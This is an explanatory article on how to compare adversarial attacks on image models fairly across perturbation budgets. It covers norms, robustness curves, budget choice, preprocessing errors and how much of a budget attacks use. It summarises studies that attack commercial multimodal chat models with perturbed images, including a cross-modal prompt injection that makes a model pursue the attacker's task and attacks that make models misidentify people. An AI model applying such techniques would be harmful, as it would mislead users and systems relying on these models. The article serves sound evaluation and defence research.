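# Comparing attack methods fairly at small and large perturbation budgets

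## Perturbation budgets and why attacks are tested at more than one

An adversarial example is an input altered, usually very slightly, to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. An adversarial attack is a procedure for producing such inputs. Anyone can change a model's answer by replacing the input, so researchers limit the size of the change. This limit is the perturbation budget, written ε. Researchers who propose an attack report how often it works at one or more budgets, and the choice of budget can affect the success rate more than the choice of attack.

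Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, tested their method, FRA-Attack, on three commercial chat models that can read images: GPT-5.4, Claude-Opus-4.6 and Gemini-3-flash. The attack alters one picture so that the model describes another picture, which the attacker has picked. Over 100 pairs of pictures, the average success rate ran like this:

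| Budget ε (out of 255) | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 4.0% | 28.3% | 60.0% | 80.0% |

Only ε differs between the columns. Quoting only the first column would suggest an attack hardly worth defending against, with 12 successes in 300 attempts, while quoting only the last would suggest a serious vulnerability in three major products. Yuan and colleagues use ε = 16 by default. They attribute the failure at ε = 4 to the change being too small to shift the model away from its natural caption, and they concede that ε = 32 is far above what the field treats as imperceptible.

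### How to measure the size of a change

A computer stores a greyscale image as a list of numbers from 0 to 255, one per pixel, and an attack adds a small positive or negative amount to each. A norm measures the overall size of these changes as a single number. The ℓ∞ norm is the size of the largest change to any pixel. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is ordinary straight-line distance.

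A value of ε means little without a norm, because which of two changes is smaller can depend on the norm. For example, if three pixels have values 100, 150 and 200, change A might move them by +8, −8 and +8, which gives it an ℓ∞ size of 8 and an ℓ2 size of √192, about 13.9. Change B adds 12 to the first pixel only, so its size is 12 in both norms. An ℓ∞ budget of 10 allows A but not B, while an ℓ2 budget of 13 allows B but not A.

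The two norms can differ much more in a real image than in one with three pixels. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) states that the ℓ2 size is at least the ℓ∞ size and at most √d times as large, where d is the number of values in the input. The images in the FRA-Attack tests measure 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so d is 150,528 and √d is about 388. Changing every value by 16 gives an ℓ∞ size of 16 and an ℓ2 size of roughly 6,200.

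The table uses ℓ∞ budgets, so at ε = 16 an attack may change each colour value in a pixel by at most 16 on the 0–255 scale. Many researchers rescale pixel values to between 0 and 1, which makes the same budget 16/255, or 0.063.

### What counts as success

The attack success rate is the share of inputs on which the attack achieves its goal within the budget. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs the model still classifies correctly under attack at a given ε. Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 images correctly without an attack, and an attack at ε = 8 flips 54 of those 90. Robust accuracy is 36%. The success rate is 60% if it is calculated over those 90 images, and 64% if it is calculated over all 100 and the ten the model already got wrong count as successes. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) note in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that researchers differ on whether the original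 input has to be classified correctly, so two teams can publish different numbers for the same outcome.

Chat models make this harder because they write captions instead of choosing from a list of labels. Yuan and colleagues had each model caption both the altered picture and the target picture, asked GPT-4o to score how similar the captions were, and counted a success when the score passed 0.5. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 raises FRA-Attack's success rate against GPT-5.4 at ε = 16 from 44.5% to 75.4% on their full set of 1,000 pairs, which is about as much as the average success rate rose between ε = 8 and ε = 16.

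Attacks also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack succeeds if it causes any error, while a targeted attack has to produce one chosen wrong answer, which is much harder. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes a 2017 contest in which the best untargeted entry fooled the competing defences 78% of the time and the best targeted entry 40%.

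Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attack uses the internals of the model it is tested on, usually the gradients, which show how to change each pixel to increase the model's error. A transfer attack has no such access. The attacker computes the change on a surrogate model that anyone can inspect, then tries the result on the victim model. Inputs that fool one model often fool others, but Kurakin and colleagues put the share that transfers anywhere from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the models and the data.

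FRA-Attack is a targeted transfer attack. It uses three versions of CLIP, an openly available image encoder, as surrogates. When Yuan and colleagues used only one of them, success against GPT-5.4 fell from over 40% to 6%. FRA-Attack's poor result at ε = 4 is therefore little evidence of how well an untargeted white-box attack could do at the same budget.

For that reason, a perturbation budget ε is small (conservative) or large (aggressive) only relative to a stated model, task and type of attack. What counts as large also depends on the dataset. Carlini and colleagues observe that people can often still read a handwritten MNIST digit under ℓ∞ noise of 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale, while noise of 0.2 makes most of the small photographs in CIFAR-10 unrecognisable.

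### The robustness curve

Success rates at several budgets look like separate experiments, but they are readings off one curve. Fix an attack, a model and a rule for success. Each input then has a smallest budget at which the attack succeeds on it. Call this dᵢ for input i. The success rate at ε is the share of the n inputs whose smallest budget is at most ε:

success(ε) = (number of inputs with dᵢ ≤ ε) / n

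Suppose five images have smallest successful budgets of 3, 6, 7, 14 and 40. At ε = 4 the attack works on one image (20%), at 8 on three (60%), and at 16 on four (80%). At 32 the success rate is still 80% because the last image needs 40. Plotting the success rate for every ε gives the robustness curve, which some researchers call a security evaluation curve. This curve is the cumulative distribution of the smallest successful budgets. Other researchers plot robust accuracy, which is 100% minus the success rate, provided that images the model misclassifies without an attack count as dᵢ = 0.

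Read this way, the FRA-Attack sweep is a coarse histogram of the budget each attempt needs. About 4% of attempts need a budget of 4 or less, 24% need between 4 and 8, 32% between 8 and 16, and 20% between 16 and 32, while the remaining 20% fail even at 32. The median is between 8 and 16. This reading assumes that an attack that works on a picture at 8 also works on it at 16. It could, since any change allowed at the smaller budget is also allowed at the larger one. But FRA-Attack optimises afresh at each budget, on surrogates, so a few pictures may well succeed at a smaller budget and fail at a larger one, and the shares are net of these reversals.

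FRA-Attack is a fixed-budget attack, which searches for the most damaging change within a given ε, so each additional point on the curve requires another run. A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest change that succeeds on each input, so it returns dᵢ directly. Carlini and colleagues point out that the whole curve then takes almost no extra computation, because it only requires sorting the inputs by distance and sweeping a threshold across them. For fixed-budget attacks, they suggest a binary search on ε for each input, which takes less computation than trying every value.

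The dᵢ depend on the attack as well as on the model, whichever kind of attack produces them. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) state formally that the distance an attack finds is only an upper bound on the true smallest distance, since a better attack might have found a shorter one. High robust accuracy can therefore come from a strong model or from a weak attack. This makes defences harder to rate, but it is useful for comparing attacks. When two attacks are run on the same model, a difference between their curves can be attributed to the attacks, apart from chance and tuning. The better attack reaches a given success rate at a smaller ε.

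### Why one budget is not enough

Nobody knows what ε a real attacker would use, and real attackers don't have to stay within a fixed budget such as 8/255. Carlini and colleagues call the norm-bounded attacker a highly limited model of real threats. With malware, for example, they say the size of the change may not matter at all, as long as the program still does its damage and evades the detector. They still defend the model as precise enough for principled work, and think a system that fails against it will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers. Göpfert and colleagues describe the choice of ε and of norm as "somewhat arbitrary", and add that whether a person notices a change depends on the picture, which no norm takes into account. When the right ε is unknown, a lead that holds over a range of values is worth more than a lead at a single value.

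A single budget may also be one at which nearly every attack fails or nearly every attack succeeds, so the test cannot tell them apart. Yuan and colleagues ran four older attacks at ε = 16 against six closed commercial models, and all 24 success rates were 0% or 1%. Those results can't show whether the four attacks are equally weak or whether one would start succeeding at ε = 20 while the others kept failing. At the other extreme, Carlini and colleagues point out that high success is guaranteed with an ℓ∞ budget of half the pixel range, because an attacker can turn any image solid grey and no model can do better than guess. Differences between attacks show up at budgets between these extremes, and it is hard to say which budgets those are before running any tests.

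A sweep over ε also checks the attack for errors, since a success rate that falls as ε rises points to a fault. The curves for two attacks can cross, so which attack does better can depend on ε. Scionis and colleagues make this point about curves for different models, but it also applies to curves for different attacks.

Testing at several values of ε also makes new results easier to compare with old ones, which is probably a large part of why it is done. Earlier papers used different values, with 8 and 16 common for photographs, so reporting several makes it more likely that one of them matches.

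The drawback of testing at several budgets is that each one adds another set of runs, and attacks on commercial models also require paid calls to a vendor's service. Yuan and colleagues used 100 pairs instead of 1,000 for their sweep to keep the computation manageable. That is reasonable, but it means their figures at the other budgets are based on a tenth as much data as their headline results at 16.

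### Where the practice came from

Researchers compared attacks over a range of budgets before doing so became a rule. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) attacked the image classifier Inception v3 at values of ε from 2 to 128, using all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Under a one-step attack, accuracy stayed roughly level up to ε = 32, then fell to almost zero by 128. An iterative version was more effective below ε = 48 but did not improve at larger values. In the rest of their experiments, they kept ε at 16 or below, where the perturbation is invisible or looks like faint noise.

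In 2017 Google Brain ran a competition at the machine-learning conference NIPS (now NeurIPS) that tested attacks at a range of budgets. *CAAD 2018* (2018), a paper on a later contest, describes the rule as a whole-number ℓ∞ limit, ε, from 4 to 16, which the organisers would choose at test time. Kurakin and colleagues report that, in practice, the organisers split the images into batches of 100 and drew ε for each batch at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16. The organisers told each attack program the value and then projected every image it produced back inside the limit, so no attack could gain by exceeding it.

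An entrant who had prepared only for ε = 16 would have been at a disadvantage on the other batches. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) describes the winning team's targeted entry, which adjusted to the budget by using two surrogate models when ε was below 8 and five when it was 8 or more. The competition tested attacks at several budgets, but the final score pooled all the batches, so the ranking did not show how any attack performed at each budget.

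Computer-security researchers were already plotting accuracy over a range of attack strengths. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a survey of the first decade of adversarial machine learning, illustrates this with two hypothetical classifiers. The one that is more accurate when there is no attack is less robust as the attack gets stronger.

In 2019, Carlini and colleagues wrote a checklist for people evaluating defences. It includes plotting success rate against budget, up to a budget large enough for the attack to reach 100%. The same year, Göpfert and colleagues defined the robustness curve mathematically and proposed it as a replacement for measurements at a single budget. Their curve describes a model under the best possible attack, and they left estimating it for deep networks to later work. Seven years later, the advice has been only partly adopted. Scionis and colleagues complain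 that current benchmarks still evaluate models at one arbitrary ε.

### What a comparison has to hold equal

The NIPS organisers gave every attack the same images, the same ε on each batch, the same defences to beat and the same limit of 500 seconds per batch. They did not have to worry about tuning, because each team tuned its own entry and had every reason to do it well. A researcher who runs a new attack alongside other people's has no such safeguard. For a difference in success rates to reflect a difference in method, the following have to be the same for every attack:

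- The values of ε, which the researcher picks before seeing any results and which should include a conservative and an aggressive one.
- The meaning of ε: one norm and one pixel scale, with a check on the realised perturbation, which is the change an attack actually makes and can be smaller than the budget allows.
- The effort at each budget, both in tuning and in computation. A common unit for computation is the query, one forward or backward pass through a model.
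- The task: the same inputs, goals and victim models, and for transfer attacks the same surrogates.
- The scoring, meaning one rule for success and one decision about which inputs count in the total.

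## Choosing the small and the large budget

Whether a budget is small or large depends on the model, task and attack, so a researcher can't simply copy a pair of budgets from an earlier paper. Some budgets are conventional, though. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers, uses white-box ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. Researchers who test transfer attacks usually use 16/255.

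Image size probably explains part of the difference between the two white-box values. A 224-by-224 ImageNet picture has 49 times as many colour values as a CIFAR-10 picture. If an attack changes every value by the full budget, the ℓ2 size of the change is about 440 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 and about 1,550 on ImageNet at ε = 4. Transfer attacks get a bigger budget because the attacker has to follow surrogate models' gradients, and part of the resulting change has no effect on the victim model.

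Two papers treat a budget of 8/255 differently. In *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) altered an image so that a model carried out the attacker's task instead of the one the user typed. Their default budget was 16/255, and they also tried 8/255, 12/255, 20/255 and 24/255. They call 8/255 a strict constraint, and report that the attack still succeeded more than 70% of the time on every model they tested at that budget. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) ran a standard transfer attack on commercial chat models and chose 8/255 as a compromise between success and visibility. Their targeted success rate was close to zero at 4/255 and much higher at 16/255.

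The choice of victim models probably explains much of this. Yang and colleagues ran their sweep with one open model as the surrogate, and note that attacks transfer better between models with similar architectures. On the same photographs at ε = 16, their attack succeeded against Qwen2.5-VL only 12.75% of the time, even with the closely related Qwen2-VL as the surrogate, so "strict" would understate the difficulty of ε = 8 for that model.

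Victim models can differ just as much within one experiment. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, tested a targeted transfer attack called M-Attack-V2 at ε = 4, 8 and 16. At ε = 8, it succeeded 98% of the time against Grok 4.7 and 44% of the time against GPT-6 Astra.

The choice of budget also depends on the attacker's goal. Zhang and colleagues took photographs of ten public figures and perturbed each one towards each of the other nine, which gave 90 altered pictures at ε = 8. Four chat models failed to name the real person in 84% to 96% of cases, but they named the intended person in only 22% to 54%. The same budget on the same pictures therefore gives a success rate close to the maximum for an untargeted attack and a moderate one for a targeted attack.

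### Two limits on the large budget

A large ε stops being useful when people can see the change, or when the change alters the correct answer.

Zhao and colleagues tested the first limit in a small study. They showed people 50 pictures in random order, 25 altered by M-Attack-V2 and 25 untouched, and asked them to label each one as perturbed or clean. These are the averages over ten groups of participants:

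| | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Altered pictures labelled as perturbed | 27.4% | 42% |
| Clean pictures labelled as clean | 93.1% | 98% |
| Overall accuracy (guessing gives 50%) | 60% | 70% |

Zhao and colleagues stress that people looking for altered pictures missed 58% of them at ε = 16. But when participants called a picture perturbed at ε = 16, they were right about 95% of the time, compared with about 80% at ε = 8. So people can sometimes see the perturbation at ε = 16 and, less reliably, at ε = 8. The study covers only one attack, and its description gives neither the group sizes nor the viewing time, so I would treat these figures as rough.

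In a second study, ten people each saw 40 pictures, ten from each of four attacks, all at ε = 16. Zhao and colleagues told them that half the pictures were perturbed and asked them to pick the 20 most perturbed. They picked 84% of the pictures from AnyAttack, 54% from SSA-CWA, 32% from M-Attack-V2 and 30% from its predecessor, M-Attack. All 40 pictures were perturbed, and everyone had to pick 20, so the four percentages had to average 50%. They show which attacks are easier to see, but not how often people would notice each attack in ordinary use.

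The ranking is still informative because all four attacks had the same ε. SSA-CWA's changes were slightly larger on average than AnyAttack's in both ℓ1 and ℓ2 norm, yet people picked its pictures much less often. A change's visibility depends on its pattern as well as its size. Zhang and colleagues also found that at ε = 8 the change was barely noticeable in some of their pictures and more apparent in others. To claim that an attack is imperceptible at the large budget, a researcher has to test that attack's own pictures.

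The second limit is that the original label must still be correct for attack success to mean anything. Carlini and colleagues say that most CIFAR-10 photographs become unrecognisable under noise that corresponds to ε = 51. Targeted attacks may reach this limit at a smaller ε, because they push a picture towards a specific class. Yang and colleagues compared their attack with an older one, which they call CI, and saw sheep-like patterns in its pictures when the target was a sheep and cat-like patterns when the target was a cat. If a person also sees a sheep, a model that answers "sheep" hasn't clearly made a mistake.

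Both studies by Zhao and colleagues asked people whether pictures were altered, so neither tested whether people could still recognize what the pictures showed. Researchers can easily add this test by showing people the altered pictures without the originals and asking them to label what they see. They can then rule out any budget at which people do clearly worse than on clean pictures.

### Are the standard budgets realistic?

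Lorenz, Strassel and colleagues (2021) argue in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* that the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is unrealistically large. They found that even simple algorithms could almost perfectly detect images altered at that budget by AutoAttack, the group of attacks that RobustBench uses. An attacker who wanted to stay hidden would need a subtler attack. The researchers therefore doubt that a model's RobustBench score indicates how robust it would be in practice.

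The usual reply is that a benchmark budget is a measurement point, not a forecast of what attackers will do. I think this reply mostly works for comparing attacks. If attack A beats attack B at ε = 16 under equal conditions, we learn something about the two methods even if no real attacker would use 16. But the reply doesn't support claims that A is a practical danger or that it would also win at ε = 4. The objection is therefore a good reason to include a small budget, but a weak reason to leave out the large one.

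The choice of budget also depends on who will look at the picture. Zhang and colleagues showed three chat models a picture of a woman beside an altered copy of it. The models took them for two different people, even though all three could identify the altered copy by its visible noise when asked which picture someone had manipulated. For pictures with prominent text, such as a medicine box, Zhang and colleagues raised the budget to 32, because the models read text too well for a smaller change to work. Whether 32 is realistic for such pictures depends on how closely the people who see them look.

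### A procedure for fixing the grid

There is no standard pair of budgets, so they have to come from a pilot experiment. The procedure below is for ℓ∞ attacks on images, and its percentages are rules of thumb.

1. Set aside about 50 inputs that will not appear in the main comparison. Run the strongest existing attacks on them, along with the new one, at ε = 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32.
2. Find the floor and the ceiling, the budgets at which nearly every attack fails or nearly every attack succeeds. Take as the conservative budget the smallest ε at which the best attack passes 10%. Take as the aggressive budget the largest ε at which the second-best attack is still below 90%, and lower it if people start to mislabel the pictures.
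3. Fill the space between them by doubling.
4. Add one very large budget, only to check that each attack works.
5. Write the grid down in a dated, public place before the main run, and report every budget on it.

The results from Zhao and colleagues can serve as a pilot study. Against Grok 4.7, the two best attacks succeeded 57% and 24% of the time at ε = 4, 98% and 75% at 8, and 100% and 95% at 16. The aggressive budget is therefore 8, and the conservative one is probably below 4. Against GPT-6 Astra, the best attack reached only 13% at 4, and the two best reached 68% and 40% at 16, so the conservative budget is 4 and the aggressive one is at least 16. Someone testing both models would run 2, 4, 8 and 16 on each, and accept that a few of the results will be near 0% or 100%.

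Separate inputs are necessary because a pilot on the test images would let chance results on those images influence the choice of budgets.

Doubling covers a wide range with few budgets. Going from 1 to 32 takes six, while steps of 4 from 4 to 32 take eight and leave nothing below 4. Equal steps also put too many points at the top of the range. In the sweep by Yang and colleagues, the step from 8 to 12 raises the budget by half, but the step from 20 to 24 raises it by only a fifth. Success was already above 70% at 8, so most of the rise happened below the first budget they tried. If success jumps from near zero to near 100% between two neighbouring budgets in the pilot, it's worth adding a budget between them.

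The very large budget can reveal a fault in an attack that doesn't show at smaller budgets. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from attacks on models that classify rows of a data table. BIM, an iterative attack, succeeded 100% of the time on the MiniBooNE dataset at a moderate budget, but only about 40% of the time at the largest. With the step size cut from 0.2 to 0.05 and the number of steps doubled to 20, BIM's success rate stayed high at every budget.

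A white-box untargeted attack should reach 100% success when the budget is half the pixel range. A transfer attack may fail at that budget even if its optimisation works, because its changes don't carry over to the victim model. Transfer attacks should therefore be checked on the surrogate model, where the attacker has the gradients.

### Giving each attack its own budget

TabAttackBench also uses a different way of choosing ε, which gives each attack its own budget. It tests five attacks on four models and eleven datasets, with every numerical feature rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and plots success rates over budgets from 0.01 to 1. To compare how noticeable the changes are, it finds the budget at which success first levels off for each attack, model and dataset. The most common of these values for each attack becomes that attack's standard budget, which is 0.3 for FGSM, BIM and PGD, and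 1 for DeepFool and C&W.

There is a reasonable idea behind this. Attacks level off at different budgets, and a single ε may catch one at its best and another halfway up its curve. But it changes the question, as two invented attacks show:

| ε | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 50% | 80% | 81% | 81% |
| Attack B | 20% | 45% | 70% | 85% |

Attack A's success rate levels off at a budget of 0.3, while attack B's doesn't level off before 1. B wins by 85% to 80% when each attack gets its own budget, but A wins by 80% to 45% when both get 0.3. The first comparison measures how well each attack does with as large a budget as it can use. The second shows which attack does better at the same budget, which is the evidence required for a claim about tight budgets.

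The standard values in TabAttackBench are also hard to compare because the attacks use different norms. FGSM, BIM and PGD limit the ℓ∞ size of the change, while He and colleagues class DeepFool and C&W as ℓ2 attacks. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 allows an ℓ2 size of at most 0.67 on a dataset with 5 features, and about 3.1 on one with 105. So it can be tighter than an ℓ2 budget of 1 on one dataset and much looser on another.

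The most common value can also be a poor summary. TabAttackBench's appendix lists 44 levelling-off points for each attack, one for every pair of model and dataset. For C&W, only 14 are at the standard value of 1. For DeepFool, 17 are at 1 and 16 are at 0.5, so a change in one pair could have halved its standard budget.

The rule also fails when an attack has no effect at any budget, because its curve is flat from the start. C&W changed no features when it attacked a simple linear model on two of the datasets, and the appendix gives its best budget on both as 0.01.

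The effects of using different budgets in different settings can even look like findings about the models. On the house_16H dataset, success for the three ℓ∞ attacks levelled off at ε = 0.3 on two models and at ε = 0.1 on the other two. The reported ℓ2 size of the changes was 0.91 to 0.95 on the first two models and 0.29 to 0.36 on the others. These sizes differ by a factor of about three, as do the budgets, so it looks as though the separate budgets were still in use here, despite the standard values. If so, the choice of ε would explain most of the difference in size. He and colleagues suggest instead that differences between the models' decision boundaries may explain it.

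To compare how noticeable attacks are, I would instead fix the success rate at, say, 80% and find the smallest change with which each attack reaches it. An attack that never reaches 80% counts as a failure.

### Choosing budgets after seeing the results

An author who picks the budgets last can pick the ones that flatter the new method. The full results from Zhao and colleagues show how much room this leaves. The table gives the lead of M-Attack-V2 over M-Attack, in percentage points:

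| Victim model | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 9 | 21 | 28 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 12 | 33 | 24 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 13 | 37 | 34 |
| Grok 4.7 | 33 | 23 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11 | 22 | 6 |
| Average | 16 | 27 | 19 |

Someone promoting M-Attack-V2 could report only ε = 8 and claim an average lead of 27 points, or raise the lead to 31 by picking the budget with the largest lead for each model. A rival could report only ε = 4, where the average lead is 16 points. All of these numbers would be accurate. Zhao and colleagues published results for all three budgets (ε = 4, 8 and 16) and used ε = 16 for their main results, so they didn't choose the most flattering budget.

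Choosing the budget after seeing the results can also make a new attack look better than an equally good one. Suppose two attacks each succeed half the time at every budget, and a researcher tests each on 100 inputs per budget. If the results are independent, the gap between the measured success rates at each budget has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The average gap is zero, but a researcher who always reports the budget with the widest gap in favour of the new attack will show an average lead of about 6 points with three budgets to choose from, and about 8 points with five. In practice both attacks run on the same inputs and neighbouring budgets give similar results, so the effect is usually smaller.

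Fixing the grid in advance prevents this, as long as the author reports all of it. An author can still add a budget later, perhaps because a reviewer asks for one, but should say that they added it after seeing the results.

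## Making the same budget mean the same thing for every attack

A grid of 4, 8 and 16 is fair only if every attack program applies those numbers to the same quantity. Attack code comes from many research groups with different conventions, and one wrong conversion can cut an attack's real budget to a quarter of the intended value without producing an error message. Even when every program applies ε correctly, some attacks use almost all of the budget and others use little more than half.

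### Scale and normalisation

A budget of 16 is 0.0627 on the 0–1 scale. Some programs use a scale from −1 to 1, which is twice as wide, so the same budget is 0.125 and entering 0.0627 gives a budget of 8. Entering 16 in a program that expects the 0–1 scale removes the limit, but that mistake is easy to spot because the pictures turn to noise.

Rounded decimals are harder to notice. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 59 attacks, gives its ℓ∞ budget as 0.03. That is 7.65 on the 0–255 scale, and since an ordinary image file stores whole numbers, a pixel value can change by at most 7. This doesn't affect comparisons within the benchmark, where every attack gets the same 0.03, but it matters to anyone who copies the results into a table of attacks at 8/255. Rounding can change a small budget by a larger proportion. The exact value of 4/255 is about 0.0157, so writing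 0.015 lowers the limit from 4 to 3, and writing 0.02 raises it to 5.

Normalisation causes larger errors. Most image models first subtract an average from each colour value and divide by a standard deviation, which in the usual ImageNet settings is 0.229 for red, 0.224 for green and 0.225 for blue. If a program applies ε after this step, the real pixel budget is ε times the standard deviation. A nominal ε of 16 becomes about 3.6, less than the budget of a competing attack at ε = 4. CLIP encoders use standard deviations of 0.26 to 0.28, so the same mistake reduces 16 to about 4.3.

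The remedy is to treat normalisation as the first layer of the model, so that the attack works on plain pixels. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines its budget on plain pixels and also requires every pixel value to stay between 0 and 1.

### Between the attack and the victim model

An attack computes decimal pixel values for an image of one size. Before the image reaches the victim model, it is converted to whole numbers, often resized and sometimes compressed, and each of these steps changes the perturbation.

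Suppose the victim model halves a picture's width and height by averaging each block of four pixels. If the attack raised all four pixels by 16, the average also rises by 16. If it raised two by 16 and lowered two by 16, the average doesn't change, and with random signs the typical change is 8. Resizing therefore weakens a fine-grained perturbation more than a smooth one. This is a real difference between attacks, so a comparison shouldn't correct for it. But every attack should save its pictures at the same resolution, because otherwise the victim's resizing may weaken one attack and not affect another.

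If an attack shrinks a picture to fit the surrogate model and then enlarges the result, the enlarged picture is blurrier than the original and can differ from it by more than ε at sharp edges. It is safer to enlarge only the perturbation, add it to the original picture and apply the ε limit again.

In *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023), each victim model uses the preprocessing from its official implementation, and the attacker doesn't know the details. This rule is sensible because it prevents attacks from gaining by tailoring their images to one victim's resizing method.

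Clipping keeps pixel values between 0 and 255, so a pixel at 250 can rise by only 5, even if ε is larger. If values were spread evenly over the range, about 3% would lack full room in one direction at ε = 4, and 12.5% at ε = 16. The loss is similar for every attack on the same pictures. Forgetting to clip is worse, because a value of 250 + 16 = 266 can wrap round to 10 when written to an 8-bit file, turning a nearly white pixel almost black.

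**Rounding** to 8 bits moves each value by up to 0.5, whatever the budget, so the error is larger relative to a small budget. The typical error, measured as a root mean square, is 1/√12, or about 0.29. Some programs drop the decimals instead of rounding, which can lower a value by a whole unit. For example, if a pixel of 100 should rise by 4, the computer may calculate 103.99999, which the program saves as 103.

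| Share of the budget | ε = 4 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical rounding error (0.29) | 7.2% | 1.8% |
| Largest rounding error (0.5) | 12.5% | 3.1% |
| Loss of one whole unit | 25% | 6.3% |

Dropping decimals can also break the limit. A pixel that should fall from 100 to 96 may come out as 95.99999, which the program saves as 95, a change of 5 instead of 4.

Rounding most affects attacks that spread a small ℓ2 budget over the whole picture. An ℓ2 size of 0.5 on the 0–1 scale, spread evenly over a 224-by-224 colour picture, moves each value by only a third of a unit on the 0–255 scale, so rounding to the nearest whole number erases the perturbation. An attack can avoid this problem by rounding during its search. AdvINN, the attack that Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) propose in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via Invertible Neural Networks*, includes a module that rounds pixel values and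 keeps them between 0 and 255.

**Compression.** JPEG compression also rounds, but it rounds wave patterns instead of pixels. It splits a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, expresses each block as a mixture of these patterns, and rounds each pattern's strength to a multiple of a fixed step. With the standard brightness table at quality 75, the step for the finest pattern is 50. If the picture contains nothing else at that frequency, a wave of that pattern with a height of 4 has a strength of 16, which rounds to 0, while one with a height of 16 has a strength of 64, which rounds to 50. So the same pattern can vanish at ε = 4 and largely survive at ε = 16.

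Zhao and colleagues compressed M-Attack-V2's pictures with JPEG at quality 75 and tested them on three older chat models. The attack's success rate went from 99% to 97% against GPT-4o, from 67% to 68% against Claude 3.7, and from 97% to 82% against Gemini 2.5. The effect of compression therefore depends on the victim model as well as the attack. These pictures had a large perturbation budget, so the results don't show how JPEG would affect the same attack at ε = 4.

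Researchers comparing attacks should save the images from every attack in a lossless format such as PNG. If they want to include compression, they should apply it as a separate step with the same settings for every attack.

### How much of the budget an attack uses

An ℓ∞ limit allows any number of values to change by the full ε. To compare how much attacks use, it helps to average over the d values in a picture. If δⱼ is the change to value j, then:

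mean change = (|δ₁| + … + |δ_d|) / d

root-mean-square (RMS) change = √((δ₁² + … + δ_d²) / d)

The mean change is never larger than the RMS change, and the RMS change is never larger than the maximum, which must not exceed ε. Dividing the RMS change by ε gives the share of the budget that an attack uses. An attack that changes every value by the full ε uses 100%, while one that changes a quarter of the values by ε and leaves the rest alone uses 50%.

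Zhao and colleagues report figures for several attacks at ε = 16 that they call ℓ1 and ℓ2 but don't define. These are almost certainly the mean and RMS changes. The true ℓ1 size of such a change would be in the thousands on the 0–1 scale, and the printed figures are far smaller. In every row, the ℓ1 figure is below the ℓ2 figure, which is below 0.0627, the value of ε on the 0–1 scale.

| Attack | ℓ1 figure | ℓ2 figure | Share of budget filled | Success against GPT-6 Astra |
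|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 0.030 | 0.036 | 57% | 40% |
| FOA-Attack | 0.031 | 0.036 | 57% | 44% |
| AttackVLM (B/16 surrogate) | 0.034 | 0.040 | 64% | 1% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 0.038 | 0.044 | 70% | 60% |
| AnyAttack | 0.054 | 0.057 | 91% | 28% |
| SSA-CWA | 0.059 | 0.060 | 96% | 11% |

M-Attack-V2's RMS change is 22% larger than M-Attack's. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that the newer attack uses more of the allowed budget. Some of its gain may therefore come from a larger perturbation instead of a better-aimed one. But a large perturbation alone doesn't make an attack effective. SSA-CWA uses nearly the whole budget and succeeds 11% of the time, while AttackVLM uses more of it than M-Attack and almost always fails.

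Their sweep over budgets, a separate set of runs, allows a rough estimate of how much of M-Attack-V2's lead over M-Attack comes from larger perturbations rather than better-aimed ones. In the sweep, M-Attack-V2 succeeded 68% of the time against GPT-6 Astra at ε = 16. M-Attack's RMS change at that budget was 0.037. M-Attack-V2's was 0.025 at ε = 8 and 0.044 at ε = 16, so it would match M-Attack's at a budget of about 13. Interpolating linearly between M-Attack-V2's success rates at 8 and 16 gives an estimated 59% at that matched budget, which reduces its lead from 28 percentage points to 19.

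Across the five victim models in the sweep, the same calculation reduces the average lead from 19 points to 14. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, it turns a 6-point lead into a 3-point deficit. These results suggest that size explains roughly a quarter of the average lead at ε = 16, though each success rate is based on only 100 pairs of pictures and the interpolation is crude.

Attacks also fill a larger share of the budget as it shrinks. M-Attack fills 59% at ε = 16 in the sweep, 64% at 8 and about 70% at 4. M-Attack-V2 fills 70%, 80% and about 89% at the same budgets. The share probably rises because the attacks take similar steps at every budget, so more pixels reach the limit when it is smaller. A researcher therefore has to measure the realised perturbation at each budget.

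Dai and colleagues provide more evidence that aim matters. They ran seven transfer attacks at 16/255 and averaged success over seven victim models and the surrogate. They report picture quality as PSNR, a logarithmic measure. The RMS change on the 0–1 scale is 10^(−PSNR/20). By this conversion, MDCSMI filled about 84% of the budget and succeeded 47% of the time, while the related MDCSMEF filled about 63% and succeeded 81% of the time.

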